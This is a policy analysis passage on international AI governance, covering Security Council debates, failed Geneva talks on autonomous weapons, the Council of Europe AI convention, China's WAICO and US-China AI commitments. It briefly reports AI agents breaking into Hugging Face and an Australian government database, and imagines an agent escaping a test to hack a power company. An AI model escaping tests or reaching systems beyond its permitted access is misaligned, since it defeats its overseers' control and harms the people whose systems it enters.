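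He repeated the point about the main channel on 24 November, in the open debate where Guterres made his claim about trusted technologies. He also warned governments to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was probably thinking mainly of American restrictions on technology exports. But the Council can issue orders only about threats to peace and security, so the same argument could justify keeping most AI questions away from it.

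Russia's deputy ambassador agreed in September that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report. Under this approach, the UN could host talks but would have very little role in making binding rules.

The United Kingdom wants common rules but is looking for them elsewhere. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies' warnings could not be ignored "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), named four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", including prompt incident reports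 and checks by independent experts. G20 agreements are not normally binding, and four of the Council's permanent members would be negotiating there without the threat of a vote. (France, the fifth, takes part too, so the G20 at least includes every government with a veto.)

France comes closest to asking for binding rules. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. He said that capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Yet a day earlier, Macron had told the General Assembly that France intended to join the race to build frontier models. France has also found few partners on the Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a non-binding joint statement on AI that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025. Only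 France, Denmark and Greece joined it.

The Council has begun to prepare. An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to UN News' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026). The group can't adopt rules, but it could give members a place to work on a text before a crisis. The Council had no such place for terrorist financing in 2001.

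### Whether a narrow resolution could escape a veto

The most promising subject is the use of AI by non-state actors to make biological weapons. Fu called in September for firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that abuse AI. Amodei suggested that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, with an AI system to verify compliance. A text modelled on resolution 1540 would also let each state write its own controls, which is roughly what Russia asked for.

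Even if Council members agree on the danger, they may fail to act. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a US-Japanese draft resolution reaffirming the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to back Guterres's call for a ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China argued over whether to mention the WHO.

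An AI resolution would raise its own difficulties for China and the United States. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and Fu told the Council that states should encourage open source. Once those models became capable enough to be dangerous, this openness would be hard to reconcile with a duty to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. American officials might fear that a committee reading national reports on AI would become the global governance they have rejected. The sponsors could limit that risk by setting an expiry date, or by giving the work to the existing 1540 committee instead of creating a new one.

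A resolution on loss of control is much further off. It would put duties on American developers that Congress has not imposed, and no administration is likely to accept UN rules that it has declined to require at home. If Congress passed one of the bills before it, the American position could change, because a resolution would then hold foreign competitors to rules that American companies already had to follow. The United States sponsored resolutions 1373 and 1540 for much the same reason.

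A disaster could also change the politics, as it did in 2001, but the effect would depend on its cause. If terrorists used an American model to start an outbreak, Washington might want a resolution within days. If an American company's own AI agents caused the damage, Washington would have more reason to shield the company from the Council. Governments could also act without waiting for a disaster. The Council is due to review how states carry out resolution 1540 around the end of 2027, and it could then spell out that the duty to outlaw help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons extends to help from AI.

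## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In his 24 November speech comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, Guterres again called on states to open negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, Xinhua reported. Three days earlier, a conference in Geneva had failed to open such negotiations. States have discussed these weapons under UN auspices since 2014, longer than they have spent trying to agree a binding rule on any other use of AI. Most states want such a rule, but a few of the strongest military powers do not.

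An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A drone meets this definition if a soldier sends it to search a valley and it strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank, but not if a pilot chooses the target and gives the order to fire. Some older weapons come close to meeting this definition, such as the ship-mounted guns that have fired automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, but that armies have not yet deployed them widely.

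### A convention in which any state can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol and would bind only the states that consented to it.

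The United States or Russia could therefore let other countries adopt a protocol without joining it themselves. But the parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop the others from even starting to negotiate. This is stricter than the rule in the Security Council, where only five members have a veto.

Some defend consensus because it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The parties also reached consensus in October 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, which armies had not yet begun to use. The United States had been developing such lasers and gave them up only weeks earlier.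 Agreement was probably easier because these lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not. The parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not binding and ban nothing. The principles affirm, among other things, that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The group then stalled. In December 2021 sixteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and South Africa, said in a joint statement delivered by Switzerland (2021) that the way its work had ended "disappointed us deeply".

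The parties gave the group a new task in 2023, to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised as governments commented. After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026.

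The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, which the group had never agreed on before. It also affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions ethics, design and development, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

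Several of those cuts concern the stage at which a manufacturer could prevent a failure. Traceability would also help investigators work out whether the commander, the software or the sensor was at fault. The report still has measures on responsibility and accountability, but without those references it is a weaker basis for holding manufacturers to account. Guterres wants that kind of accountability for AI in general.

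### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides accept that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought, applies to autonomous weapons. It forbids attacking civilians, and it forbids attacks likely to harm them out of proportion to the military gain. The two sides disagree about whether autonomous weapons need further rules.

In *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those designed or used to apply force against people, with binding restrictions on all others. Mexico and New Zealand also want to ban some systems and limit the rest, and Austria and Brazil want a binding protocol.

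A commander might send a drone to hunt for army trucks across 200 square kilometres for six hours. At launch, she does not know which truck it will attack or whether a bus will be beside it. Supporters of a treaty want agreed limits on, for example, the kind of target, the area and the length of the mission. The United States says the law already covers this case, because launching the drone is unlawful if she cannot expect it to tell trucks from buses. It therefore wants experts to clarify how existing rules apply, and states to share their practices voluntarily.

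That answer works for the clearest cases, but it leaves each army to judge how much uncertainty is acceptable. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches". Russia sees no convincing reason for new prohibitions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. They might, if they are more accurate than frightened soldiers, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would not prevent that reduction in harm. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, is harder to defend against this argument because it would rule out even highly reliable weapons.

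Another, simpler motive for opposition is that the United States and Russia are developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions on doing so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Israel sides with them. The positions of other military powers are less clear-cut. India wants more time for deliberation and does not want a treaty to stigmatise new technology. China supports developing rules within the CCW, but only on terms acceptable to all. Before the November conference, Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

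### Large majorities in New York

Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly can make decisions by vote. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
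| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the Geneva group's work, and further exchanges |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on an instrument within the CCW |

The full Assembly confirmed the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States joined them in 2025. It voted no again on 29 October 2026, alongside Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while nine countries abstained, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

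These votes overstate the support for a treaty, because the resolutions did not go as far as calling for one. Even the 2026 text called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. A stricter count by Human Rights Watch in September found 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, which is still a majority.

### The review conference of November 2026

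In 2023 Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last realistic chance to at least begin negotiations by that deadline. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

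Russia began by blocking the agenda. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) is the best account of what followed, although its publisher, Lex International, campaigns on the issue. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". The majority kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included the phrases "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

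The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether to make it binding only after that, so any opponent can block the text first and its binding status later.

The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ministry has a point, since the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the opponents gave up very little. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", which also applies to AI more generally.

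Governments can also reach understandings outside these talks. The United States has reported one with China on keeping people involved in military decisions made with AI, but there is no published text of it.

### The landmine treaty

Supporters of a weapons ban have gone outside the CCW before. In May 1996 its parties tightened their protocol on landmines but still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it outside the CCW, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, then refused to sign when it did not get them. China, India and Russia did not sign either. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March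 1999.

More than 160 states eventually joined, and together they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013. The treaty accounts for only part of this fall, because some wars also ended and donors paid for a great deal of clearance.

The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The United States barely used them after 1991 and became the largest funder of clearance, although it had banned exports before the treaty existed. Countries showed the least restraint where mines seemed most useful. Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia,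 have since left the treaty. Casualties rose to about 17 a day in 2024.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could follow Canada's example or go through the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. But some countries that favour rules oppose leaving the CCW. South Africa, for example, wants negotiations but warned in September that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions.

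Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than mines. Many officers thought they could manage without mines, whereas armies increasingly expect autonomy to decide battles, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Inspectors can recognise a mine on sight, but a software update might be enough to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. A treaty without the main military powers could still bind its members and put some pressure on other states, but it would probably restrain Russia or the United States least in a war they feared losing.

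### Weapons for armies and products for the public

The consensus rule was part of the obstacle in Geneva, and any civilian AI body that worked by consensus would face the same problem. Governments would have to agree on a voting rule before they negotiated the substance.

States' political resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons may not fully carry over to rules for civilian AI. A weapons treaty limits what a government's own army may do, while most rules for civilian AI would limit companies, which governments already regulate. In the Chicago Convention, states accepted common standards for airliners but exempted their military aircraft. A failure to agree on weapons is therefore weak evidence that states could not agree on how AI developers should report incidents. But the most capable civilian models also matter to national security, and the closer a rule came to limiting those capabilities,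 the more the negotiations would resemble the ones in Geneva.

Guterres warned the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring. If a treaty covered only civilian AI, a government could shield a model from inspection by classifying it as military, even if the developer sold nearly the same model to the public.

Canada's method suits frontier AI less well than it suited mines. A country that clears its minefields makes its people safer, whatever its neighbours do. An AI treaty without the United States and China would protect its members much less, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

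## Agreements and organisations outside the UN

Some governments have tried to agree on AI without waiting for all 193 UN members. The Council of Europe has written a treaty that the United States has signed but China has not. China has founded an organisation that does not include the United States. The two countries also talk directly, though officials have described some of what they agreed only in remarks.

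### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) deals first with governments' own use of AI. If a city buys software that decides who gets public housing, for example, the national government must make sure that applicants can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. It must also adopt measures to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems. These measures include, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use and after any significant change.

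Those two words give each government a great deal of discretion. The convention sets no test that a model must pass and names no dangerous capability. One country could test every large model and another hardly any, and both could claim to comply.

Article 3 gives governments a similar freedom over companies that are not working for the state. Each party must address the risks these companies create, either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The United States pressed for this kind of flexibility during the negotiations. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an official register, records three declarations. Norway will apply the duties to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which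 already binds them. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify any.

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. A government could therefore keep a frontier model largely outside the convention by reserving it for its intelligence agencies.

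Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, so a government applying the convention would first have to decide whether the test had put anyone's rights at risk. A risk to rights would be easier to argue if an agent had reached patients' medical records than if it had reached only a company's servers.

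National bodies do most of the checking. Each party must give one or more of them the independence, powers and staff to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot inspect a developer or fine a government. This system is similar to the peer review in the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

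None of these duties binds anyone yet. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). On 23 October the Dutch register showed no ratification other than the EU's.

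The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month period that begins with the fifth ratification. It is not in force in December 2026, because even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027. At least three of the next four ratifications must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. Fifteen members have signed and could ratify.

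### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become a monopoly. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists WAICO's planned work as training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. They include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds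 Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight.

Countries seem able to join without choosing China's side. Georgia has signed both this agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by then, according to Tanner and colleagues. WAICO also plans the kind of capacity-building that governments put first in the consultations before the UN Dialogue.

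The founding agreement's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The ministry mentions no power to make binding rules, inspect developers or penalise members. Members may well owe contributions, as in most international organisations, but none of the functions that China has announced would oblige an AI company to do anything, so there is little compliance to check.

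WAICO could still gain some influence over companies if its members bought only models that passed common tests, much as large buyers use WHO's list of medicines. Chinese developers would probably benefit most, since China hosts the organisation and is by far the strongest AI power among its members.

The ministry describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues instead see WAICO as part of an alternative structure that China wants to build.

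WAICO could later become a UN specialised agency, as the World Tourism Organization did in 2003 after existing for almost thirty years. The General Assembly would have to approve this, and the United States has no veto there. But UN status would not give WAICO any powers beyond those its members had given it in its own treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting.

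The second Trump administration agreed to a new dialogue after the president visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the Washington summit that September, American officials wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Laurie Chen of Reuters. Some of the commitments since then are much more firmly documented than others.

| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Where it is recorded |
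|---|---|---|
| 26 September | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, to meet in November | Written statements by both governments |
| 26 September | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| 19 November | Some guardrails for AI, undefined | Trump's oral account |
| 20 November | Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | A television interview with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary |

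The September commitments are the firmest, but they come from two separate statements. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the Chinese statement was a single page with little detail. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference is minor, but governments usually settle such wording before they sign a joint text.

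Neither statement is legally binding. The announcements also do not specify what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one or what it must tell the other side. The 1986 nuclear notification convention is much more specific about when a government must give notice and what the notice must include. Even a working communication line is of little use if one side does not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

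The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's systems. Beijing has to decide within hours whether this is an attack, and a call from Washington could explain what happened. But Washington may not know yet, because California gives developers up to fifteen days to report most critical incidents. Both countries would have to require much faster reporting from their own developers before they could rely on the channel in an emergency.

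Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump opposed global rules that he thought could hold AI back, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting.

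Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A person might approve every strike or might only switch the system on, and either government could call either arrangement human involvement. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it concerned one identifiable decision and both governments put it in writing.

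Nobody checks any of these commitments, and some advisers think it should stay that way for now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical good practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. It would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Leaving these topics out would probably make the talks easier to sustain, because disputes over chips would be less likely to end them. However, each government would be free to ignore what it learned from the exchange.

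Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* puts more weight on the agencies working under the leaders. It argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless those agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on decisions. Frequent summits give officials deadlines but cannot make up for agencies that lack these abilities. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

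### A few states first, or everyone from the start

One argument for an agreement among a small group of countries is that a rule enforced by both the United States and China would reach most frontier AI training, since the two together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. A small group also has fewer governments that can block a text, and other countries could join once the rule worked.

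The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a good precedent for an agreement made outside the UN. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, but could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 they settled in less than two weeks for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could largely monitor from outside the others' territory. By the time the treaty entered into force that October, more than a hundred states had signed it. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

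The three governments could move quickly because they had found a limit they all wanted and could check. Washington and Beijing have not found one for AI. Their talks involve only two governments but have so far produced less in writing than the Council of Europe, where 57 states and the EU agreed on a treaty in about two years. The number of governments evidently matters less than whether the important ones are willing to accept a limit.

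The Council of Europe's AI treaty gives some support to the argument that a small group of countries can agree on binding rules more easily than the whole UN. Its negotiators, mostly democracies with similar legal traditions, wrote binding duties while the UN was still arranging a dialogue. But to reach agreement, they had to let each country choose how to cover companies and accept broad exemptions. China, the second-largest AI power, took no part.

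Widening that treaty will also be harder than its supporters tend to suggest. A country outside the Council that did not help to negotiate it, such as India or Kenya, can join only once it is in force, and then only if it is invited and every existing party consents. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) quotes Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, calling it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach".

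The Council's convention on cybercrime gained members over two decades, but some of the countries that stayed out helped to create a competing treaty. It opened for signature in November 2001 and, like the AI convention, needed five ratifications to enter into force. It had four when it was as old as the AI convention is now. It entered into force in July 2004 and now has about eighty parties, many of them outside Europe. India refused to join, partly because it had no role in the drafting. Russia also rejected the convention and campaigned for a UN treaty on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

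Guterres objected to governance by small groups when he said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", as quoted in UN News' *Guterres* (2026). The objection is partly about fairness, since people everywhere will live with the results. It is also practical, because governments that had no say in a rule have less reason to enforce it and may suspect that it protects the advantage of those leading in AI.

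The US–China talks give them grounds for that suspicion. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, Australia most needed to know, but a channel between the US and China gives Australia no right to be told. Trump also didn't present the Shenzhen talks as a first step towards wider rules, since he rejected global regulation at the same summit.

Other countries would still be worse off if the United States and China did not talk at all, and Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that the rest of the world has a strong interest in their cooperation. How much it matters that other countries are excluded depends largely on whom a rule restrains. The test ban limited the three states that wrote it and reduced radioactive fallout for everyone, which helps explain why so many others signed. An agreement in which the United States and China restricted their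 own developers could win support in the same way, but one that mainly stopped other countries from catching up would not.

The incident channel would be the easiest part to extend to other countries. Washington and Beijing could promise to warn any country affected by an AI incident, even if it had signed no agreement. Governments could ask for that promise at the Dialogue's May 2027 session. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that these separate efforts might eventually come together in the UN's processes.

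## Proposals for an international AI agency, and how it would check compliance

The American and Chinese commitments of September 2026 do not provide for inspectors. An international AI agency could supply them, but the people who have proposed one disagree about whether it should certify national regulators, license models, control access to the technology or enforce a ban on the most dangerous training.

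*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, sets out four main options: a commission to establish what experts agree on, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to develop AI and spread access to it, and a joint project for safety research. The UN's Scientific Panel already does much of what the paper proposed for the commission. Only the governance organisation could hold a developer to account, and the paper does not settle how it would persuade countries to join or keep its standards up to date.

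### Certifying countries

A month later, Robert Trager and colleagues worked out one version of that organisation in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries rather than companies or models, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. States would agree on minimum standards, each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether national rules and their enforcement met the standards. If a country failed, members could ban imports of products that relied on its AI and stop selling it advanced chips.

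Governments might accept this fairly easily, because the foreign auditors would deal with a regulator and not need to see a company's code. But the penalty works only against a country whose models other members can do without. If the United States, which has no federal licensing authority for frontier AI, failed an audit, other members would have to ban models that their own banks and hospitals use.

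Guterres's AI Risk Management Framework is looser. It would introduce common tests and outside evaluation, but his outline includes no prohibitions, overseer or penalties. Xinhua reported that he had already asked the General Assembly for the framework in September, two months before the Bridgetown summit, warning that "the danger is technology without accountability".

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the safety theme at the Geneva Dialogue, suggest a quicker way to write the standards. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they want the UN to build a common baseline from existing texts, such as the G7's code of conduct and the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. They also want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. The G7 and Seoul texts are voluntary, so governments would still have to decide which parts to make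 binding.

### Licensing models

Bengio told the Security Council in September that governments should license frontier AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, the same three examples Guterres uses. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy. They would have to carry liability insurance and report security incidents (Bengio). Because developers would need a licence before training, it would also cover a company's internal use of a model. Bengio did not say whether national regulators or an international body would issue the licences, or what would happen to a company that trained a model without one.

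Amodei would intervene later. Ryan (2026) reports in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that he proposed, in a June essay, outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A government could block or reverse a release if the assessors found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

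That would be a national power. His proposals to the Security Council were weaker and would not let an international body stop a release. According to Xinhua, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also wanted common tests and a system for notifying other governments of serious incidents.

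Both company heads also offered to slow development voluntarily. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe (Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had slowed development on its own before and would do so again (Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*, 2026). Under a licensing system, someone outside the company would decide when it had slowed enough.

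### Access as a reward

Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman called in February for a body similar to the IAEA. By July he had a more specific proposal, a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. It would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Presumably, a participant that broke the rules would lose access.

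This is close to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and has the same weakness when applied to AI, because losing access would hurt a country with no good alternative but would matter little to China. The forum would also steer customers towards American companies, including Altman's own. He put more weight on governments at the Security Council, where he said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters). He asked for common ways to measure capabilities, rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities.

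### Prohibitions

In September 2025, more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The signatories included Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and former presidents of Colombia and Ireland. They wanted the limits to be "clear and verifiable" (quoted in Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*) and backed by robust enforcement. Governments would choose the limits, but the call's organisers suggested some, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that can copy themselves without permission.

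Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted at the time that the call would change little, largely because of American opposition. That has proved right so far, as there is still no agreement less than four weeks before the deadline. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking for one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He addressed the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain, a much smaller group than the whole UN and the one with the means to enforce a limit.

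The most detailed prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. It would work as follows:

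- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Parties would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Violations would lead to diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then, if necessary, other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The restrictions might last for decades.

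The limit is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most heavily regulated group. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would let people keep using models like it but would ban training another at that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, cost investors money and end the American lead. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies these losses, so the case is much weaker for anyone who puts the risk far lower or expects safety research to succeed soon. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

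| Proposal | What it would forbid or license | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's governance organisation | Would set standards for advanced AI | Member states | Left open |
| Trager's certification of countries | AI products from uncertified countries | International auditors, using standards that states agree | Import bans and no advanced chips |
| Guterres's framework | Nothing so far; common tests and outside evaluation | Governments, by negotiation | Not specified |
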